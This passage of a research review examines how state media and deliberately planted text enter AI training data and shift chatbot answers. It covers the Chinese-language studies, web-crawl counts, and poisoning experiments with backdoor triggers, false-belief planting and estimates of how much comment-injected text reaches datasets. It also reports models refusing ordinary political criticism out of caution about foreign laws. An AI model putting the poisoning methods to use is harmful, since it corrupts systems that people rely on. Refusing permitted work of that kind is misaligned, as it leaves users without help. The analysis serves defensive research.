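The data-void explanation could still hold if the void is in Russian-language sources. A subject with plenty of good sources in Latvian may have few independent ones in Russian, and the assistants mostly seem to search in the language of the question. This is plausible, but reliable Russian-language material may exist and rank below Russian state sources. Calling that a data void stretches the term. If it covers every case in which a poor source ranks first, it describes the result rather than explains it.

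The NATO centre changed its assessment as more data came in. In September 2026 its director, Jānis Sārts, said that deliberate poisoning of AI models around the Latvian election was the most likely explanation. According to the Latvian news site bb.lv (2026), he based this on a similar test in another country, which had not produced the same results. Two months later, the centre's full report included the Swedish comparison, where Russian answers showed the same pattern at a lower rate. The report attributed the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages.

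The later conclusion is better supported. Russia has spent decades publishing in Russian for readers abroad, and AI assistants now retrieve that material when someone asks a question in Russian. Much of it comes from influence operations aimed at people rather than AI systems. Pravda's pages do reach some answers, especially about obscure stories, and Guerra and colleagues show that deliberately planting content can work for such stories.

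Deliberate targeting could still explain part of the difference between 34.6% in Latvia and 20.9% in Sweden. The difference could also come from the larger amount of Russian state material about Latvia, where the treatment of Russian speakers has been a Kremlin theme for years. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to check when the cited pages first appeared and whether their publishers had changed them to suit AI search.

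## Is state media already in the training data, and does it change answers?

A chatbot can repeat a government's message without retrieving anything if it learned the message in training. Developers seldom publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer its contents from public datasets and from how models behave. The most thorough attempt is *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues, published in *Nature* in May 2026. It consists of six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries. Waight and colleagues accept that each result has other possible explanations, but they argue that state control of the media best fits all six.

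### Scripted news in a public dataset

The researchers chose China partly because its government's control of the press leaves traceable evidence. Central government bodies, including the Communist Party's Publicity Department, send newspapers scripts to print. In earlier work, some of the team had identified 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022 that appeared to follow them. For the new paper, they added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

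The first study looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. The researchers compared documents by their five-word sequences, using

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a and b record how often each sequence occurs in the two documents. The result is 0 if they share no sequences and 1 if they have the same sequences in the same proportions. A score of at least 0.2 counted as a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs scoring between 0.2 and 0.3, and judged that 86% and 95% of them involved copying, either from each other or from a common source.

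About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. The rate was much higher among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98%. For football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

Most of the matching pages shared only some passages with state articles. Only 12% came from known government or news sites. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotech company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Waight and colleagues think most matches come from official wording that has spread across the Chinese internet, so a developer who excluded only official outlets would miss most of them.

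Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's own summary for general readers, says that state-produced news is 41 times more common in such a dataset than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure counts pages on any site that share text with state media, but for Wikipedia it counts only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, which is a fairer comparison, the ratio was still large, at about 12.

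### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

Outsiders do not know whether OpenAI or Anthropic trained on CulturaX or a similar dataset. The second study therefore tested whether their models could reproduce state media text. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of the state collections, gave each model the first ten words, and checked whether it produced the rest. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web.

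The percentages do not estimate how much state media the models trained on, because the researchers chose phrases that a model would be likely to memorise. The test was also fairly lenient. An ending counted as a match if changing less than about 40% of its characters would turn it into the original. In one published example, a list of the party's guiding doctrines breaks off at Xi Jinping's name. The model supplied the rest of an official title, "Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era", which it could have learned from an encyclopedia, and then continued differently from the original.

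In a more convincing test, the researchers randomly chose three-sentence passages from scripted articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models could reproduce some of those too. It is hard to see how they could have done this without training on copies of the articles.

### What extra training did to a small model

The third study tested whether such text changes answers by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a small open model from Meta with very little Chinese in its original training data. The ideal test would be to train two large models that differed only in the amount of state media in their training data, but that is too expensive.

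The researchers trained one version of the base model on scripted news, a second on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from the same years, and a third on Chinese web pages that matched neither state collection. They then gave all three the same post-training in English. They asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the base model's.

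After only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the answers to "Is China an autocracy?" clearly differed. The base model and the version trained on ordinary web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news described China's system as a hybrid, and the one trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

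The gap between scripted and unscripted news is the most useful result. Both sets were in Chinese, came from state-controlled media and covered similar events, so language and choice of topics probably don't explain the gap. The wording of the scripts seems to have had a separate effect.

The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not how much more favourable they were. The same 6,400 articles also might not have the same effect on a commercial model. The experiment added them at the end of pretraining, and models tend to be influenced more by recent text. In normal pretraining, the articles would be scattered among billions of other documents. Llama 2 had also been trained on so little Chinese text that it had few other accounts of Chinese politics in that language to offset them. A repeat with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, so the effect is not unique to Llama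 2.

The slant survived post-training, which might have removed it. But the researchers post-trained the model on a standard set of English instructions, and commercial developers do far more, including training on political neutrality.

### Asking the same question in two languages

The extra training had its strongest effect on answers in Chinese. The effect carried over more to Japanese, which shares many written characters with Chinese, than to languages with other scripts. This suggested a way to look for the same effect in commercial models, which outsiders cannot retrain. If a model was trained on Chinese state media, its answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government when someone asks a question in Chinese than when they ask it in English.

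This comparison uses the English answer as an imperfect substitute for the answer of a model that never trained on Chinese state media. State media can affect English answers too, so the gap between the Chinese and English answers may understate its effect. The gap may also overstate the effect, because Chinese and English writing about China differ for reasons other than state control.

The fourth study began with GPT-3.5, which could not search the web, so its answers had to come from training. The researchers asked it 70 questions about China, such as whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". They translated the answers so that each pair was in the same language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which was which. They chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 75.3% of the time.

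For 191 questions about other countries, the rate was 52.8%, close to chance. But on some of these questions, most of the assistants preferred the Chinese version, and on others most preferred the English one, so language affected these answers too.

The team then used AI judges to compare answers to a larger set of questions. On China, the judges rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Each company's larger model had the bigger gap. Answers in Chinese also tended to be more favourable to Russia and North Korea, but were not clearly more or less favourable to the United States or Britain. Sympathetic coverage in Chinese state media could explain the result for North Korea, which national pride can't, although Chinese writers might also hold such views independently.

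Questions written by researchers may not resemble what people ask, so the fifth study used real questions that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party. It took 822 from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All four models again answered more favourably in Chinese.

The researchers estimated from a hand-checked sample that only about 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations began with a question or request about Chinese politics. In nearly half of the political conversations in the sample, users asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or work document. In about 30%, they wanted information or an opinion. A slanted essay might reach more people than a slanted answer, because the user may give it to someone else.

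### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds outside China. It used 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one country's media would probably dominate the training data in that language. Spanish would not qualify, because Spanish-language media come from some 20 countries. For each country, the researchers put about 134 questions to four models in both the national language and English. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index from the campaign group Reporters Without Borders.

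The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its own language favoured its government and institutions. In the freest countries, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

Countries with little press freedom differ from the others in many ways. For example, models may write less well in Turkmen than in Swedish, and poor command of a language could make answers blander. To check, the researchers asked the models about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. If weak language skills caused the pattern, it should have appeared in these answers too, but it mostly did not. However, answers in the languages of countries with low press freedom were somewhat more favourable to China. The check used only about 30 questions per language, so it could have missed a small effect.

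The results are more consistent with state control of the media in general than with state media alone. Besides running its own outlets, a government can jail critics, block sites and put pressure on private newspapers, which reduces criticism even in independent text. Removing state outlets from training data would not restore that criticism. India and Turkmenistan are both in the index's lowest category, yet Li and colleagues found that state media supplied only about 0.2% of web pages in Hindi, compared with 8.3% in Turkmen.

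### Could the companies' own rules explain it?

A rival explanation is that companies may have used post-training to make their models cautious about governments that punish criticism. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test of ten models by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. On average, the models refused 34% of requests to criticise politicians or monarchs in five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14% in five freer countries.

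Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but fulfilled all five requests for one about Donald Trump. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning nearly always mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarchy. The testers were in Australia, where those laws do not apply.

A model's treatment of local law can therefore lead it to protect a government, whatever it has learned from state media. This explains the language gap less well. The Board compared countries using identical prompts for each, so its test doesn't show that models grow more cautious in Chinese. Two of the ten models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused none of the requests for political material.

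Refusals could have distorted the original studies, which presented them to the judges as answers. A refusal usually loses to a real answer, so a model that refused more often in one language would seem less favourable in that language. When the team repeated the fourth study on newer models, they dropped every question that a model had refused in either language, and the gap remained. But a model can also soften its criticism without refusing, and no test so far separates such caution from the effect of training text.

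A model might also take a question in Chinese as a sign that the user is from China and give an answer it predicts such a user would like. The favourable answers about North Korea count somewhat against this, but don't rule it out.

Waight and colleagues acknowledge two main limits. Their collections capture only part of what the Chinese state influences, and there is no commercial model trained without state media to compare against. They also warn that a company could close the language gap without solving the problem. For example, a chatbot could translate every question into English before answering, but any slant in the English answers would remain.

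### Do newer models do the same?

The models in the *Nature* paper were out of date when it appeared, so the team repeated several of the studies. *Model Audit*, on the paper's companion website, covers nine models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had a fairly small gap, with the Chinese answer more favourable in 59% of comparisons. This is a good example of what the measure misses, because the model's English answers already praised China's "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* therefore ranks the models against one another. It uses a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each combination of model and language a strength s, so that

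P(i is judged more favourable than j) = sᵢ ÷ (sᵢ + sⱼ)

DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked first in both languages. Its odds of giving the more favourable answer were about 40 times those of an average model, so it would do so in about 98% of comparisons with an average competitor. A model can therefore be heavily slanted even if its answers differ little between languages.

The link with press freedom also persisted in newer models. *Cross-National Audit* again leaves out refusals, which ranged from 2.5% of questions for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models may have refused the most sensitive questions, so the results are less complete for models that refused often.

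*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models completed more of the state media phrases than older models did. Part of the increase may come from changes to the test. The researchers told the new models to continue the text without comment, let them write up to four times as much, and accepted a match anywhere in the answer. They also applied the new matching rule to the older models' answers, but those answers were shorter and had less room for a match. The changes matter less when comparing phrases within one model, and the models still completed state media phrases more often than phrases from general web text.

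### Did governments intend this?

Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. The dates support this view, since newspapers printed the scripted articles between 2012 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. The scripts were for Chinese newspaper readers, whom the party had good reason to address with or without AI models. The team say in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models, but they expect attempts in future.

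Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, compares this with the claim by NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi that state-backed outlets often publish false claims mainly to infect AI models. The two views are compatible, because Sadeghi was writing about outlets that imitate legitimate media and the *Nature* paper is about China's domestic press. But there is much stronger evidence that the domestic press, which was not aimed at models, affects a model's weights than that the imitation outlets do.

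### How much of the web is state media?

The *Nature* studies examined one country's media in detail. In October 2026 Li and colleagues published WorldStateMedia, a much broader collection of 118 million articles in 114 languages from 136 countries, which they also used to test how retrieved state media affects answers. They took the articles from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training datasets built from Common Crawl, by searching for the web addresses of outlets listed in the State Media Monitor database. The database gives each outlet one of seven independence ratings, which the researchers reduced to "controlled" and "independent". The BBC counts as independent, while RT and Al Jazeera count as controlled.

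Among English-language state media pages, the controlled share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Most of the rise came in two stages. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while independent ones held steady. Around 2024, independent pages fell to a fraction of their earlier number while controlled pages changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the drop in independent pages to publishers blocking crawlers. That is the most likely explanation, though they inferred it from page counts and did not check which outlets had changed their settings.

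The 93% is easy to misread as a share of all news, or even of the whole web. State media of both kinds made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, with a peak of about 0.6% in early 2017. Multiplying the two sets of figures gives each kind's share of all English pages:

Controlled: 0.36% × 39% ≈ 0.14% in 2013, and 0.19% × 93% ≈ 0.18% in 2025

Independent: 0.36% × 61% ≈ 0.22% in 2013, and 0.19% × 6% ≈ 0.01% in 2025

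Controlled outlets therefore have only a slightly larger share of the English web data than in 2013, and about half their share in early 2017. The main change is that independent public broadcasters have almost disappeared from the data. The count includes private news organisations only if the database rates them as captured by a government. Many independent private news organisations also restrict crawlers, so controlled outlets' share of the news in the data may have grown more than these figures suggest. Li and colleagues did not measure this.

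The labels slightly exaggerate the trend. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, was reclassified from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33% to 82%. "Controlled" is also a broad label, and South Africa and Singapore each have more controlled pages in English than China does.

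The loss of independent pages may not affect every developer equally. A company can license articles from publishers that block its crawler, or use crawls from before the blocks. A developer who relies on recent public crawls has neither option.

State media matters most in languages with little other text online. The last column of the table is the product of the other two, and it is a minimum because some outlets in the database have no rating.

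| Language | State media, share of all pages | Rated controlled, share of state media pages | Controlled state media, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Turkish | 3.4% | 91.4% | 3.1% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
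| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% | 0.15% |

The Uyghur dataset has only 166,000 pages, so state media's 17.8% is about 30,000 pages, which a single busy outlet could publish. In Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, the share is also high, but all of it comes from independent broadcasters. A high share of state media is therefore not in itself a sign of propaganda.

The Chinese figure of 0.2% is lower than Waight and colleagues' 1.64% mostly because the two teams counted different things. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted any page that shared enough text with state media. Only 12% of those pages were on known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the teams used different datasets and lists of sites, but it suggests that counting outlets misses most of the state's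 wording on the Chinese web.

### From a web archive to a model

DFRLab's April 2026 audit examined an earlier stage, the Common Crawl archive itself. It found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site's output grew even faster, so the crawler was collecting only part of it.

These counts don't show that any model trained on the articles. Developers filter out duplicates and low-quality pages, and they choose which monthly releases to use and how much to take from each kind of source, so an article can be dropped at several points. The Pravda sites' machine-translated copies seem especially likely to be dropped, since they resemble both duplicates and low-quality text. CulturaX and FineWeb have already been filtered this way, so finding state media in them is stronger evidence than finding it in the raw archive, but it still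 doesn't show what a particular company used.

In DFRLab's recitation test, Llama 3.1 405B reproduced the RT story about laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word, but nothing from Doppelgänger's site. DFRLab could not run a useful test for Pravda because Llama's training text ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles. Its researchers knew of no newer base model that was both large enough and open to outsiders. It is therefore still unknown whether models have trained on articles from Pravda, the network researchers most often suspect of writing for AI models.

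Common Crawl saved only empty copies of Glassbridge's article pages, but it captured the paid press releases on the Chinese firms' sites because those releases load without JavaScript. Llama could recite some of them, including the phone numbers and web addresses of firms linked to the group. It had apparently learned advertisers' contact details more reliably than the state media articles the sites distributed.

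DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT result supports that, but DFRLab did not ask a finished chatbot about the laboratories. A model that can recite an article may still reject its claims when asked about them. The Llama 2 experiment is better evidence that state media can change answers, but it used thousands of articles with a consistent message, while RT's story is a single article.

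## How much planted text would it take to change a model?

Waight and colleagues used thousands of articles to change Llama 2's answers, but discussions of data poisoning usually cite a much smaller number, 250 documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 planted documents affected every size of model they trained, even when the largest models read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The result is sound, but the planted documents made the models malfunction on command and did not change what the models said about any subject.

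### 250 documents and a trigger phrase

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger phrase is present. The model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the weights described earlier). Half of the models were trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The rest, all in the two smallest sizes, were trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text.

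The researchers measured the damage by comparing the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

The planted documents were a tiny part of what the largest model read:

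250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016% of the training text

For the smallest model the share was 0.0035%, about 20 times higher, yet the effect was similar. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that this assumption fails here because larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution of the planted documents by extra clean text.

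The researchers found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, and with a third, which made a finished chatbot comply with harmful requests. For the third, they used fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Summaries of the study tend to leave out two limits. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the researchers did not test whether any backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues have since shown in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) that some do survive, and that theirs became more reliable as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

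### Why a backdoor is not a changed belief

Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 web pages could change what a chatbot says about a war or a politician, though their result is often misread that way. There are good reasons to expect a belief to be harder to plant than what they tested.

If a trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training text, the model learns what should follow it only from the planted documents. But a planted claim about who started the war in Ukraine competes with an enormous number of other documents on the subject, and developers add more of them whenever they enlarge the dataset.

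The truth may also have an advantage over a false claim that appears equally often. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one. In its main experiments, each problem appeared twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. Propaganda may not be at the same disadvantage, because a campaign can repeat one coherent story, while the errors in a messy dataset often contradict each other.

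The two effects also reach different people. A backdoor affects only conversations that contain the trigger, and an ordinary user will not type a strange phrase by accident. An operator could choose a common trigger, such as a politician's name, but then the planted text would have to compete with everything else written about that politician.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) had already tested the two separately in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They used three backdoors and one attack without a trigger, which they called belief manipulation. For that attack, they planted imitation chats in which the assistant always preferred one product to its rival, or always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. These chats made up 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens on which they trained each model.

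The bias was still measurable after post-training. In one example, a 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California. Zhang and colleagues also reported an attack that worked with only 0.001% of the data poisoned, but that was another gibberish backdoor. They did not test belief manipulation below 0.1%.

At that share, the planted text came to 100 million tokens. It covered 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, which works out to one million tokens per comparison if the researchers planted both kinds in the same model, or two million if they planted them separately. Souly and colleagues used 420,000 tokens for their entire backdoor.

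In a medical experiment, a much smaller share of planted text affected a model's answers without a trigger. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to the review article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation at 0.001% of the training data increased harmful responses by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. The prompts were adversarial, so the 4.8% figure doesn't show how often an ordinary patient would get a harmful answer. The unchanged test scores are more worrying, because a developer who relied on them would not have noticed the increase in harmful responses.

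### Could planted text reach the training data?

All of these researchers put the planted text into the training data themselves, but a real operator would have to get it there from outside. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues first showed that this was feasible in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and a few of the addresses had expired and were for sale. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. They warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, and six adopted a check that detects altered files.

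That weakness affected particular datasets. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a more general route, the public comments under articles and blog posts. They estimated the chance that text planted in comments would end up in a training set as

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

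= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first factor is the share of pages where an outsider might be able to add text. Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them.

The second is the chance that a comment remains after software reduces the page to plain text, discarding menus and other clutter. The researchers tested this on saved copies of pages rather than live websites, replacing real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words. The software kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

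The third factor is the chance that a page passes the filters used for Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset. Rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages, an English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the remaining pages, so 5.5% passed every filter. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%, so the outcome depended mostly on the page rather than the comment.

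The paper's introduction gives the final figure as 0.15%, but the three factors multiply to 0.13%. Graf and colleagues note that this exceeds Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. The comparison is fair as a count of pages, but a planted comment adds only a few dozen words to someone else's page, while a Wikipedia article fills its own. To reach 0.13% of pages, an operator would have to comment on every page that has comments.

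The real figure is probably lower. In a larger scan, only about 23% of pages with comments had a form that accepted posts without an account. If the other factors stayed the same, counting only those pages would cut the estimate to about 0.03%. Spam filters and moderators would cut it further, but Graf and colleagues acknowledge that a saved page doesn't show these protections. Commercial developers may also use different filters from those used for Dolma 3.

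Adverts fail at the second factor, although they look like an easier way to put text on other people's websites because anyone can buy them. JavaScript inserts most online adverts into empty slots when the page loads, so Common Crawl misses them, just as it missed Glassbridge's articles. Graf and colleagues found no text adverts among more than a million advertising slots in the archive.

Running the JavaScript did not help much. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, about three-quarters of the slots held a separate embedded page whose contents the extraction software could not read. A few slots contained readable text, but none came from an advertiser.

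Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In one test, claims that one thing was better than another survived this rewriting in 65.3% of documents, but the random characters of a gibberish backdoor survived in only 1.2%. The kind of backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents is therefore unlikely to survive rewriting, but a plainly worded opinion often would.

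### What planted comments did to small models

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text like this to see whether it would affect them. They used Zhang and colleagues' method with three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges favouring one side. They planted 40, repeated as often as necessary, and kept 20 for testing. They then measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence supporting the favoured side than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

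The largest model had 1.3 billion parameters. Without planted text, it chose the favoured side 52.5% of the time before post-training and 51.3% after. The table shows the change in percentage points. The token counts assume 40 tokens of training text per parameter, the ratio the researchers used.

| Planted share of training text | Planted tokens | Change in base model | Change after post-training |
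|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | About 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 0.01% | About 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 0.1% | About 52 million | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The base model was easy to influence, but adding planted text beyond the middle dose made little further difference. Post-training then removed most of the effect, although nothing in it was meant to correct the model on cars, aircraft or vaccines. The remaining changes are small, are reported without error margins and do not rise steadily with the dose, so they may be partly noise.

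These figures are for text laid out as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. Graf and colleagues also tried the same exchanges without labels, which made them look more like real comments. At the highest dose, the unlabelled text moved the base model by 18.2 points, but after post-training the change was effectively zero (−0.3 points).

Larger models also kept less of the effect after post-training. At the highest dose, the smallest model (65 million parameters) kept about 40% of its shift, while the largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continued, planted preferences would almost disappear from commercial models, which are far larger and go through much more post-training.

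There are several reasons not to rely on that. The researchers questioned each base model in the same format as the planted text but questioned the post-trained models in a standard chat format, so part of the drop may come from the change of format. The trend covers only very small models, and Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for backdoors. The slant that Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 also survived post-training, though their planted text was much more varied than 40 repeated exchanges.

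Post-training may also hide a learned preference without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) tested this by artificially pushing a model's internal state in a partisan direction. The push made the model's text partisan before post-training, but the same push produced balanced text afterward. Because the researchers applied the push themselves, the experiment doesn't show how easily planted text could cause a similar shift. It suggests, however, that a model can write neutrally while still containing material for partisan answers, which later fine-tuning might bring out.

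A brand preference is also easy to change. Ordinary web text contains almost nothing that settles whether Citroën is better than Renault, and the clean models showed almost no preference. A claim that Ukraine has American biological weapons laboratories would be much harder to plant, because it conflicts with text the model was already trained on.

### Planting a false fact in a large model

The best tests of false beliefs in larger models come from AI safety researchers, who sometimes want a model to believe something untrue so they can see how it behaves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chatbot model from Meta, on AI-written documents that treated a false claim as true. They tried 24 claims, usually one per model. Some were plausible, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival tour, and others were absurd, such as a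 law of gravity with the wrong exponent.

With 500 documents, the models mostly still gave the true answer. They typically adopted the false belief with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. When the false claim was plausible, they also used it in related tasks and defended it when another model argued against it over several turns.

Absurd claims took more documents to plant, and their effect on the model stayed fragile. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text containing it. Propagandists rarely need claims that absurd. A false rumour that a president has banned a social network, for example, is quite believable, and when it is new, nothing in the training data contradicts it.

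Slocum and colleagues also varied the people and institutions named in the documents. Well-known names, invented names and no names worked about equally well. This gives some reason to doubt that a model in training would discount a claim just because it came from an obscure website, although the researchers tested this only in fine-tuning.

Other researchers work with similar amounts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) used 10,000 documents for each false fact planted in a model with 8 billion parameters. It also found that this training damaged the model's ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones. A developer might notice this damage, but only by testing for it.

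These numbers are 8 to 40 times larger than 250, but they are not estimates of what a propagandist would need. In Slocum and colleagues' main experiments, the planted documents made up half of the fine-tuning text, and the models were not post-trained afterward. A propagandist's documents would be scattered through trillions of tokens, and the developer would then post-train the model. Both differences probably make the task harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

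A model's general political leaning, as distinct from what it says about a single fact, depends on its training text. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) found that several models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones. They then fine-tuned models on 52,304 encyclopedia articles, using either the Wikipedia versions or those from Grokipedia, the AI-written rival from Elon Musk's company xAI. The choice of version could largely erase or reverse the difference. However, this took a large body of text that the researchers chose openly, and an outsider would have to plant something comparable without the developer noticing.

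### Fixed number or fixed share?

How much text an attacker must plant to change a large model depends heavily on whether the attack needs a certain number of documents or a certain share of the data. The table shows both cases for three amounts of training text. The first two are what Souly and colleagues used for their smallest and largest models. The third, 11 trillion tokens, is what Carlini and colleagues give for efficiently training a model with 500 billion parameters. The calculation assumes that every document has 1,680 tokens, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, and that none is filtered out.

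| Training text | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.001% | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | About 70 | About 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 1,500 | About 155,000 |
| 11 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | About 65,000 | About 6.5 million |

If a fixed number of documents is enough, larger datasets do not protect a model. At the rate the American Sunlight Project projected, the Pravda network publishes 250 articles in less than an hour. If the attacker needs 0.1% of 11 trillion tokens, the network would have to publish on a single subject for almost two years, and every article would have to reach the training data.

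The difference is even larger for comments. Graf and colleagues apply their 0.13% to the 250-document threshold and conclude that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. Their estimate mixes two kinds of attack. The threshold comes from backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, planted in documents more than 30 times as long as a typical comment. In their own training runs, Graf and colleagues planted opinions and measured the planted text as a share of tokens.

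Planting an opinion looks much harder for the attacker. If each comment has 50 tokens and each page gets one comment, 2.2 million comments would have to reach an 11-trillion-token dataset to fill 0.001% of it. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to post on about 1.6 billion crawled pages, which is most of a monthly Common Crawl release. Filling 0.1% of the dataset would take about 160 billion pages.

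Whether the number of planted documents or their share of the training text matters seems to depend on the effect. The number mattered for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, but general damage to a model's quality depends on the share. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that when researchers corrupt part of the training text at random, the model's performance on clean text worsens roughly as a power of the corrupted share.

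For mild preferences, Graf and colleagues' results are more consistent with needing a fixed number of planted tokens than a fixed share of the training data, although the paper does not make this comparison. Their model with 709 million parameters was trained on about 280,000 planted tokens at the lowest dose, and its preference moved by 11.1 points before post-training. The smallest model was trained on about 260,000 at the middle dose and moved by 9.5 points, even though its planted share was ten times higher. One dose higher, the two models were trained on about 2.8 million and 2.6 million planted tokens, and their preferences moved by 17.6 and 18.6 points.

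If this holds for larger models, the estimate of 1.6 billion pages above is far too high for a base model. The attacker would need to plant several hundred thousand tokens whatever the size of the dataset, and post-training would be the main obstacle.

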